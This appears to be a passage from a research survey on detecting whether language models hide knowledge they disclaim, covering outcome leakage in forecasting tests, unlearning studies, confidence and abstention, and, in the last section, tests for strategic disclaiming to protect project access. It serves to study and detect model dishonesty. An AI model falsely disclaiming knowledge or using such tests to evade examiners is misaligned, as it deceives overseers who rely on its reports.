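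To show that recency alone can look like leakage, the researchers tested five leading models only on questions settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none could have memorised the outcomes. They split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half and applied the usual check, which treats better performance on the earlier half as a sign of leakage. Four of the five models failed the check, improving on the crowd's Brier score by 0.044 to 0.061 more on the earlier half than on the later one.

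The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, had the latest cutoff and so the shortest period to test. When the researchers restricted all five models to that period, every difference shrank to 0.017 or less, and none was significant. They conclude that the length of the period caused the differences. This is reasonable, but the evidence is weaker than the small averages suggest, because the upper limits of the 95% intervals were still between 0.042 and 0.058.

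### Why scores alone cannot settle it

Zhang and Stadie's proof that scores alone cannot separate leakage from honest performance rests on one line of algebra. Let *m* be a model's average Brier score on questions settled before its cutoff. This equals the score it would have earned honestly minus the improvement from leakage, but the examiner observes only *m*. For any number *t* from 0 to 1,

*m* = [*m* + *t*(1 − *m*)] − *t*(1 − *m*)

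The term in square brackets is a possible honest score, and the term subtracted from it is the leakage. Suppose *m* is 0.13. If *t* is 0, the whole score is honest. If *t* is 0.1, the honest score would have been 0.217, and leakage improved it by 0.087. Both accounts predict the same forecasts and outcomes, so we can't use the data to choose between them. Adding questions makes the estimate of *m* more precise but provides no information about *t*.

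Scores from after the cutoff don't help either. They are free of leakage, but honest performance may change over time in any way, so we can't infer the honest score before the cutoff from them. The leakage could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 1 − *m*, which is 0.87 in this example.

The top of that range is absurd, because it would require an honest model to be certain of the wrong answer every time. If the examiner assumes that an honest model would do no worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%, the maximum falls to 0.12. But the minimum is still zero, so the scores can't prove that there was any leakage. They can't rule it out either, because even if a model's scores are the same before and after the cutoff, leakage may have made up for harder questions before it.

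The examiner therefore needs either an accurately known cutoff or a suitable comparison model.

### A jump at a known cutoff

If the examiner knows exactly when the training data end, they can compare questions settled just before that date with questions settled just after. A model knows almost as much about the background to a bridge that closed a week after its cutoff as to one that closed a week before, but only the earlier closure can be in its training data. If the average Brier score is 0.15 just before the cutoff and 0.21 just after, the estimated leakage at the cutoff is 0.06. Statisticians call this method *regression discontinuity*.

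The method assumes that neither honest performance nor the mix of questions changes suddenly at the cutoff, and that the model has stored no outcomes from after it. Even then, the result applies only near the cutoff. Estimating leakage on older questions also requires an assumption about how honest performance would have changed over the whole period.

The true break may also be less sharp than assumed. Reports of the last events before a cutoff may not have reached the training data in time, and some outcomes are nearly certain before they happen, such as the result of an election with a decisive lead in the polls. Both make the jump smaller, but other effects of training on the outcomes can make it larger. In Zhang and Stadie's experiment with planted outcomes, the jump was 0.052, about twice the actual average gain per question.

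A model's published cutoff may also differ from the date its usable knowledge ends. In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) measured this date for models from several companies on an economic forecasting task and found that it came up to eight months before the published cutoff. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap for Llama 3.3 70B, whose accuracy on dated financial facts fell to chance after mid-2021 despite a stated cutoff of December 2023. An examiner who relied on the stated date would look for the jump more than two years too late. For GPT-5, the measured and stated dates agreed.

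### A matched model without the outcomes

The other method uses a comparison model that has not seen the outcomes. The examiner measures how much each model's Brier score worsens from the earlier questions to the later ones and subtracts one change from the other:

leakage = (tested model's later score − its earlier score) − (comparison model's later score − its earlier score)

Suppose the tested model's score worsens from 0.12 to 0.22 and the comparison model's from 0.18 to 0.24. The estimated leakage is the difference between the two changes, 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.04. The comparison model doesn't have to be equally good, because a constant difference in skill cancels out. This method is called *difference-in-differences*.

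The method requires that the comparison model has stored none of the outcomes and that, without leakage, both models' scores would have changed by the same amount. The second condition is hard to meet. A weak forecaster makes little use of recent news, so its scores hardly worsen as its knowledge becomes outdated, and the examiner then attributes too much of the tested model's decline to leakage. If the comparison model's performance without leakage declines faster than the tested model's, the method underestimates leakage instead.

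Zhang and Stadie's test for matching trends uses questions whose outcomes neither model could have memorised. It can't use the earlier questions, because the tested model may have memorised their outcomes.

### Results on deployed models

Zhang and Stadie applied both methods to recent models, scoring forecasts relative to the crowd as before. They prompted the models with each question, its resolution criteria and its resolution date, and asked for a single probability. A positive estimate in the table suggests leakage. The last column gives the smallest true effect that each test had an 80% chance of detecting.

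| Test | Models | Estimated leakage | Detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump at each model's own cutoff, relative to two models with later cutoffs | DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 | −0.051 to 0.034, none significant | 0.053 to 0.111 |
| Change around July 2025, relative to GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-35B, Kimi-K2.6, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7, MiniMax-M3 | −0.034 to 0.020, none significantly positive | 0.046 to 0.098 |
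| Jump at GPT-5.5's cutoff, relative to forecasts that older GPT models made in real time | GPT-5.5 | 0.078 (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124) | – |

Most of the tests therefore found no significant leakage, but they could easily have missed effects of a few hundredths. The July 2025 test is also weak for its main subject, Qwen3.5-35B, because that date probably falls inside the model's training period. The test would miss any leakage that was equally large before and after that date.

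The methods can detect leakage when it is large. Zhang and Stadie also tried them on programming problems with known release dates, from a period in which other researchers had documented contamination. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed significant jumps of 9.0 and 9.5 percentage points in the share of problems solved, each at its own cutoff and at no other date tested.

The positive result for GPT-5.5 comes from the best comparison. The public benchmark ForecastBench keeps forecasts that GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.1 made before the events happened, so these forecasts can't contain remembered outcomes. GPT-5.5's advantage over them was larger for questions settled just before its December 2025 cutoff than for those settled just after. The difference was 0.078, and still 0.074 after correcting for the models' slightly different trends.

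Only 60 of the questions were settled before the cutoff, compared with 339 after it, which is one reason for caution. The researchers also found jumps at dates with no cutoff, including a significant one of 0.030 at 1 April 2026, though even the largest, 0.048, was below the lower end of the interval for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's jump in the first test was only 0.034 and not significant, but the comparison models in that test had cutoffs in January 2026 and could have memorised the same outcomes, which would hide part of the leakage. Some leakage in GPT-5.5 near its cutoff still seems likely.

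### How much of the January result survives

The August objection does little to weaken the January paper's conclusion that the instruction failed. A model that obeys an instruction to use only knowledge from before 2023 should not benefit from knowing more about 2024 than about 2025. If it uses an engineers' report from October 2024 to predict the bridge closure, it has disobeyed the instruction, even if it has never read about the closure.

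The conclusion that the models recalled outcomes is less secure, and it is the one that matters for a disclaimed fact. If a model has stored only the engineers' report, its claim not to know whether the bridge closed is true. Jia tested whether models use general knowledge of a period by labelling economic data from one month with the date of another and asking for market predictions. In all six models of the 2026 generation, the pessimism of the predictions followed the false date more than the true one. The models were using general knowledge of the period on the label, such as a financial crisis, rather than recalling the outcome of a particular question.

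The headline figure of 52% therefore doesn't measure recall. With the instruction, the average gap was about 0.07, not much more than the 0.044 to 0.061 that Zhang and Stadie found where recall was impossible. The comparison is rough, because Zhang and Stadie scored forecasts relative to the crowd and Li and colleagues did not. Some of the gap probably also arises because the later questions required the models to forecast further ahead.

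The late-2024 questions provide better evidence of recall. Treating GPT-5.1 as the comparison model, the difference-in-differences formula gives

(0.23 − 0.136) − (0.21 − 0.204) = 0.088

This difference is larger than those Zhang and Stadie attribute to recency, but it probably overestimates the effect of recalling outcomes. GPT-5.1's training data ended before these questions were settled, so DeepSeek-V3.2 also had more recent news about their background. The two models are not matched in the way the method requires.

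The sharp changes at each model's own cutoff, 0.13 and 0.17, also point towards recall because they are well above the spurious gaps. Li and colleagues correctly argue that harder questions would have affected both models at the same time. But recency also depends on each model's own cutoff, so the different dates don't rule it out. Only an abrupt change would rule out recency, and scores averaged over three months can't distinguish an abrupt change from a fast gradual one.

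The mostly negative results from August don't contradict the January findings. DeepSeek-V3.2 is the only model whose forecasts both papers tested for leakage. The August test used questions that were settled from January 2025 onwards, around or after the model's cutoff as given by Li and colleagues, so it had few outcomes to memorise. Some of the models in the January experiment therefore probably recalled some outcomes, but these scores can't show how much of their advantage came from recall.

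### From instructed ignorance to a model's own disclaimer

A model instructed to act as if it doesn't know a fact can leave that fact out of everything it writes and still use it. This finding also applies to ordinary disclaimers, even though instructed ignorance is not a report by the model about itself.

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) found that instructed ignorance works much better on direct questions than on dependent ones. The researchers told three models to act as if their knowledge ended at an earlier date. When asked directly about something that had changed since then, such as who was president, the models switched to the older answer about 82.5% of the time. When the later event only affected the answer indirectly, they did so about 19.2% of the time. For example, a model told that its knowledge ends in 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, as scheduled. As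 in counterfactual substitution, memory and honest derivation lead to different answers, so an answer of 2021 is strong evidence that the model is recalling the pandemic, which the question never mentions.

Reasoning models did better on the indirect questions, at around 71% for DeepSeek-R1 and 50% for OpenAI's o3. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reports that prompts based on recall improve compliance further, especially on indirect questions. In *TEMPO*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) trained models with rewards for using only evidence from before a given date, which reduced leakage from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%. But those figures count claims in the written output, so they wouldn't reveal a fact the model used without stating it.

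Qian and colleagues provide the closest evidence on a model's own disclaimers. They collected 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, such as monthly inflation rates and share prices. In one prompt, the model had to choose a value and say whether it knew it or was guessing; in a separate prompt, it only had to choose the value. GPT-5, for instance, said it did not know Intel's closing share price for January 2021 but guessed the correct value of $55.51.

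The table shows how often each model chose the right value for facts it had disclaimed. The researchers measured where each model's knowledge ended and compared facts from before and after that point. The last column estimates the share of disclaimed facts about which the model had useful stored information, using the usual correction for guessing with the later facts as the baseline.

| Model | Correct, before knowledge ended | Correct, after knowledge ended | Estimated share stored |
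|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75% | 33% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53% | 34% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 32% | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31% | 27% | 5% |

With samples of this size, the differences for GPT-4o and Llama could easily be due to chance, but the result for GPT-5 could not. The information must have come from GPT-5's weights, because the prompts contained no premises from which to derive the values, and if the options themselves had given the answers away, GPT-5 would have done about as well on the later facts.

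Telling GPT-5 to answer as of a past date barely changed its accuracy, which went from 76% to 75%. But the share of answers in which it claimed to know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%. Someone who saw only these claims would conclude that the instruction had worked almost perfectly.

These results don't show that GPT-5 had stored the exact figures it disclaimed. The options were about one typical monthly change apart, so a rough idea of the value was often enough to pick the right one. A model could also estimate January's share price if it remembered December's and February's. The researchers excluded facts for which repeating the previous month's value gives the right answer, but that doesn't prevent this kind of estimate. The after-cutoff comparison doesn't rule it out either, because a model has no neighbouring months to estimate from after its knowledge ends.

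The disclaimers were also mild, closer to hedges than to flat denials. To disclaim a value, the model chose an option that said it did not know and then gave its best guess. GPT-5 was right about 95% of the values it claimed to know and 61% of all those it disclaimed, so its claims reflected how reliable its answers were. To test whether it had stored a particular price, an examiner could ask for the price to the cent, without options, because an estimate from neighbouring months would seldom be exactly right.

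## Honest explanations that survive the controls

Suppose the examiner has ruled out derivation from the prompt. The model disclaimed the Harrow Bridge's opening year, then answered 63 when the task said only that the bridge opened after the mayor's election. A comparison model almost never gets that version right, so the tested model's answer drew on something in its weights.

The disclaimer may still have been honest. Perhaps the task led the model to recall the year when the direct question had not. The model may also have inferred the year from other stored facts, or had a best guess that it didn't trust enough to state.

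### When the direct question fails to bring up the fact

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* tests separately whether a model has stored a fact and whether it can recall it. It tests storage by giving the model a Wikipedia article up to the point where the fact appears, then having the model complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact without written reasoning. It tests recall with four questions asked without the article, two of them in the reverse direction. For example, a model may know where Oasis played their first gig but be unable to name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

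Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the 2,150 facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% without written reasoning, and 11% to 12% with it. These failure rates are high partly because a model had to answer all four questions correctly more than half the time to be credited with recalling a fact. Most failures were wrong answers rather than disclaimers, so the result applies to disclaimers only by inference.

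Obscure facts, which models are more likely to disclaim, are also harder to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed articles but could directly recall only 63.3% of those it had stored. For the most-viewed articles, the figures were 99.5% and 84.6%.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for knowledge that a model's answers don't reveal. They asked three small models about 1,700 facts, such as who wrote a book, and collected about 1,000 answers to each question. They paired correct answers with incorrect ones and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer ranked higher. One set of rankings used the probabilities the model assigned to words. Another used a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to judge from the model's internal activity whether an answer is correct.

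In one case, the researchers asked Gemma 2 9B which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. They paired each of two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", with each of four incorrect ones, making eight pairs. Ranking the answers by how likely the model was to produce them put the correct answer first in 3 pairs. Asking the model whether each answer was true got 5 right, and the probe got all 8. The model never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

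Across the three models, the probe scored an average of 40% higher than the best method based on word probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama. In a smaller test of Qwen3-32B, it was 12.5%. These percentages compare ranking scores, so they don't mean that the models hid 40% of what they knew. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had never produced it.

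The probe only had to recognise a correct answer that the researchers supplied. In the bridge task, the model has to produce the year itself, so this kind of hidden knowledge explains success on multiple-choice tasks better than success on the bridge task. A dependent task can still help a model produce a fact, because related facts in a prompt can help it recall a stored answer, as Gekhman and colleagues found in their work on written reasoning.

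To test for failed recall, the examiner can repeat the direct question in a fresh conversation with the task's cues present. The examiner would state that the Harrow Bridge opened after the mayor's election, then ask what year it opened. If the model now answers 1937, the original question probably didn't prompt it to recall the year. If the model still says it doesn't know the year but keeps giving 63 as its answer to the task, failed recall becomes a much weaker explanation.

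The cues must come from the underivable version of the task, because the original premises would let the model work out the year. The examiner should also not ask for the year after the model has answered 63 in the same conversation, since the model could then subtract 63 from 2000. The examiner should ask both questions several times, in case a single disclaimer happened by chance.

Rewording the direct question is probably a poor substitute for adding the cues. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found no significant effect of phrasing in 104 comparisons, but restoring the original context or reversing the question made a large difference.

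### When other stored facts imply the answer

The model may instead have inferred the year from another stored fact, such as the date of the bridge's fiftieth anniversary. Research on unlearning offers evidence about such cases because the experimenters know which fact they tried to remove. Wu and colleagues used invented families to show that the remaining facts can imply a removed one. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) looked for real facts that support a removed one in a similar way, though the inference is often only probable.

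They removed 200 facts from each of two small models, using five unlearning methods. For each removed fact, they asked the model about related statements, with "Yes", "No" and "Unknown" as the possible answers. They kept a statement if the model chose "Yes" and its uncertainty was at most 1, measured as

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is the probability of each answer. H is 0 when the model is certain and about 1.58 when all three answers are equally likely. OpenAI's o4-mini then rated, from 0 to 5, how strongly the statements supported the removed fact. The instructions told it to use nothing else, and the researchers found that it complied in all 50 cases they inspected.

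One removed fact was that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. Unlearning raised the model's uncertainty about this fact from 0.25 to 1.13, so the removal seemed to have worked. But the model was still fairly sure that the firm was known for Brookfield Office Properties, and that this company owned Brookfield Place. The judge could infer the removed fact from these two statements, although they don't strictly imply it.

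Counting such support lowered the measured success of unlearning by at least 20% for most combinations of model and method, and by more than 30% for over half of them. Statements the model held with little confidence also contributed, so an examiner who searches for supporting facts should include those the model hedges on. But o4-mini made the inferences in this experiment, so the results show that the models had kept useful premises, not that they would have combined them.

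Two benchmarks from 2026 test whether the models themselves can still use a removed fact when a question approaches it indirectly. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, wrote questions that follow six patterns of reasoning. Their forgetting score is

1 − (accuracy after unlearning / accuracy before)

A score of 100% means the model lost all its correct answers, and 0% means accuracy did not change. The scores below are for one of the six unlearning methods tested. This method subtracts from the model's weights the changes that training on the target material would produce.

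| Type of question | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 59.0% | 60.9% | 69.0% |
| Chain of two facts | 63.5% | 70.5% | 76.8% |
| General rule applied to one case | 52.7% | 70.8% | 65.0% |
| Same thing under another name | 39.8% | 39.4% | 57.7% |
| Several conditions combined | 69.4% | 65.7% | 70.6% |
| Elimination of alternatives | 34.9% | 25.8% | 31.6% |
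| Reasoning back from a false consequence | 27.6% | 40.6% | 52.1% |

On elimination questions, all three models kept about two thirds or more of their original accuracy, even though they had lost most of their correct answers to direct questions. This doesn't prove that they derived the removed facts from others, because many of the questions use the removed fact as a hidden step. For example, one question asks on which continent Louis Joseph held citizenship, after the researchers have tried to remove the fact that he was a citizen of France. A model that answers "Europe" may have kept the original fact or guessed from a short list of continents.

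Qian and colleagues also recovered some of the lost answers by repeating the important words of the question. Depending on the model and unlearning method, this restored between 0% and 95% of the direct answers that unlearning had seemed to remove. Where the recovery was large, the facts were probably still in the weights and unlearning had only made them harder to recall.

*GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) reports an even larger gap between direct and reversed questions. Its score runs from 0, when a model's answers contain all the words of the correct ones, to 1, when they contain none. One method raised Mistral 7B's score on direct questions from 0.253 to 0.985, so the correct answers almost disappeared. On reversed questions, the score went from 0.364 to 0.322, so the model did at least as well as before. Another method left Llama 3 8B with scores of 0.635 on direct questions,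 0.406 on questions that chain several facts and 0.209 on reversed ones. Neither model refused to answer in these tests, so they appeared ignorant because they gave wrong answers, not because they disclaimed knowledge.

Reversed questions ask about the same fact in the opposite direction, so failed recall explains these results at least as well as derivation does. Of the three studies, Wei and colleagues' provides the clearest evidence for derivation, because it identifies the supporting facts. In the Brookfield Place example, the model was too uncertain about the removed fact for it to count as support, so the judge had to rely on other statements. In other cases, the statements may have included the removed fact if the model still affirmed it.

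The examiner can look for supporting facts in the same way, by listing events that would date the bridge and asking the model about each in a fresh conversation. If the model knows about the anniversary, the examiner can ask the direct question again and have the model reason in writing, to see whether it can infer the year. But finding no supporting facts doesn't prove there are none, because the search can miss them for the same reasons that a derivability audit can miss a derivation.

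Facts that nothing else implies are safer to use. If a county register lists the Harrow Bridge as number 4471, a model cannot work out that number from an anniversary or an election. A model that disclaims the number and then uses it correctly in a sum has almost certainly stored it. Ordinary models may know few such facts, so experimenters will often need to plant them, using random numbers.

### When the model has only a best guess

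A model may rate 1937 as the most likely year and still have good reason to doubt it. It can honestly answer "I don't know" to the direct question, then use its guess because the task requires an age.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each. When it had to choose, it got 63.7% right. They then added an option to abstain and warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. GPT-4o now answered 30.0% correctly and 13.4% incorrectly, and abstained on 56.6%.

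If GPT-4o's answers to the questions it attempted both times stayed the same, it could have correctly answered about 60% of the questions it declined (33.7 of 56.6 percentage points). The estimate is rough because its preferred answer changed on about 18% of the questions. Each question also had one option unrelated to the subject, such as "Golden Gate" for the winner of an engineering award, so a solver could discard that option and guess correctly one time in three. Correcting for such guesses, GPT-4o had useful information about roughly 40% of the questions it declined. An examiner who saw only the refusals and the later correct choices could easily have suspected concealment.

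The researchers estimated GPT-4o's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the options, adjusted to match its accuracy on other questions. At a confidence of 77%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain. Ignoring small differences in question difficulty, the fitted curve is approximately

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + e^((*c* − 77)/20))

where *c* is confidence in percent. A model that followed this curve and was 60% confident in 1937 would decline about 70% of the time. If it had to answer, it would be right about 60% of the time. The threshold depends on the model as well as the prompt, since abstention rates for the four models in the main analysis ranged from 27% to 82%.

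Kumaran and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity in Gemma 3 27B that differed between confident and unconfident answers. Subtracting the pattern raised the abstention rate to 66.5%, and adding it lowered the rate to 7.0%. This is good evidence that confidence signals influence abstention, but the researchers chose the confident and unconfident cases partly by how strongly the model favoured the option to abstain. The pattern may therefore partly reflect a tendency to abstain, as well as confidence.

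Other results suggest that models use their uncertainty poorly. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models that a correct answer earned one point, an abstention earned nothing and a wrong answer cost λ points. A model with confidence *c*, expressed as a fraction, should answer only if

*c* ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

With a penalty of 10 points for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident, and with a penalty of 100, at least 99%. Yet the models almost never abstained, even when their stated confidence was well below the threshold. At penalties of 10 or more on a very difficult test, GPT-5-mini's decisions to answer or abstain matched its stated confidence only 26% of the time.

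The two studies used different models, questions and prompts, so they don't directly contradict each other. GPT-4o abstained more when Kumaran and colleagues gave it a higher confidence threshold. The models in the penalty experiment had to work out the threshold, which may be why they failed to apply it. In either case, a model's willingness to answer isn't good evidence that it is confident.

The examiner can compare the uncertainty a model states with the accuracy of its later answers. Suppose the model disclaims 100 facts and, when asked separately for its best guesses, gives each a 30% chance of being right. If the guesses are independent and the confidence is accurate, it should get about 30 of the tasks that depend on these facts right, and the number should seldom fall outside 21 to 39. If it gets 85 right, its stated uncertainty was much too high. GPT-5's results on economic figures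 are more consistent with a weak belief, because it was less accurate on the figures it disclaimed.

Stated confidence is an imperfect measure for this test. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked eight models to answer questions, rate their confidence and later decide whether to give each answer to a user or say "I don't know". The ratings predicted that decision better than they predicted whether the answer was correct, by an average of 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

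In Gemma 4 31B, internal activity just after an answer predicted the later decision with a score of 0.94, but correctness with a score of only about 0.66. A model's stated confidence may therefore partly reflect how ready it is to stand by an answer. An examiner who finds that a model understates its accuracy about bridges should check whether it also does so on subjects where it has no reason to conceal anything. If it does, poor calibration is a better explanation than dishonesty.

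A second test gives the model the same "I don't know" option in the dependent task as in the direct question. If it declines both about equally often, being forced to answer the task probably explains the original pattern. If it declines the direct question nine times in ten but almost always answers the task, a weak belief is a less likely explanation. The direct question should include the same background text as the task.

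### From recall to dishonesty

A disclaimer is *strategic* if the model could have stated the fact but disclaimed it because of the consequences of stating it. Recall shows that the weights held the information, but not whether the model could have produced the fact when asked, or why it didn't.

In a hypothetical example, a model disclaims 51 facts and then uses all of them in dependent tasks. It disclaims 50 honestly, because the direct questions fail to bring them up, and one strategically. Even if the examiner could prove that the model recalled all 51, the chance that a randomly chosen disclaimer was strategic would be 1 in 51, or about 2%.

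Repeating the questions with the tasks' cues would help. If the cues get the model to state the fact in 90% of the honest cases but only 10% of the strategic ones, we would expect it to keep disclaiming the fact in 5 honest cases and 0.9 strategic ones. The chance that a remaining disclaimer was strategic would then rise to about 15%, which is reason to investigate further but far too low to support an accusation.

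To support a charge of strategic disclaiming, the examiner needs evidence that the disclaimers depend on what the model stands to gain or lose. One version of the prompt could say that any model familiar with the Harrow Bridge will lose access to a project, while another could attach no consequences to familiarity. In both versions, the examiner would ask for the same facts about the bridge, along with equally obscure facts about a tunnel unrelated to the project.

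Suppose the model disclaims 20% of the bridge facts when nothing is at stake and 70% when access depends on them, while its rate for the tunnel facts rises from 20% to 22%. The extra rise for the bridge is (70 − 20) − (22 − 20) = 48 percentage points. Failed recall doesn't explain such a selective change, because the questions and the stored facts are the same. The rise would also be unusual for an ordinary response to risk, since the models tested by Wang and colleagues changed their behaviour little when wrong answers were penalised more heavily. But those experiments gave the models no incentive to conceal knowledge, so they provide only a rough baseline.

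The examiner would still have to rule out caution and obedience. A warning about the project might make the model more careful about bridges, in which case the extra disclaimers should mostly concern facts it was already unsure of. More disclaimers about facts it otherwise states confidently every time would be much stronger evidence of strategy. The model might also take the warning as an instruction to act ignorant, so the examiner should repeat the test with prompts that explicitly ask for an honest answer. Written reasoning in which the model states the year and then plans to withhold it would be more direct evidence of strategy, but the absence of such reasoning would not rule strategy out.

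Even if the disclaimers did not change with the stakes, that would not prove they were true. A model trained to deny a fact may falsely deny it whatever the consequences, as the gender model probably would. In that case, the examiner would need to find out what the training rewarded.
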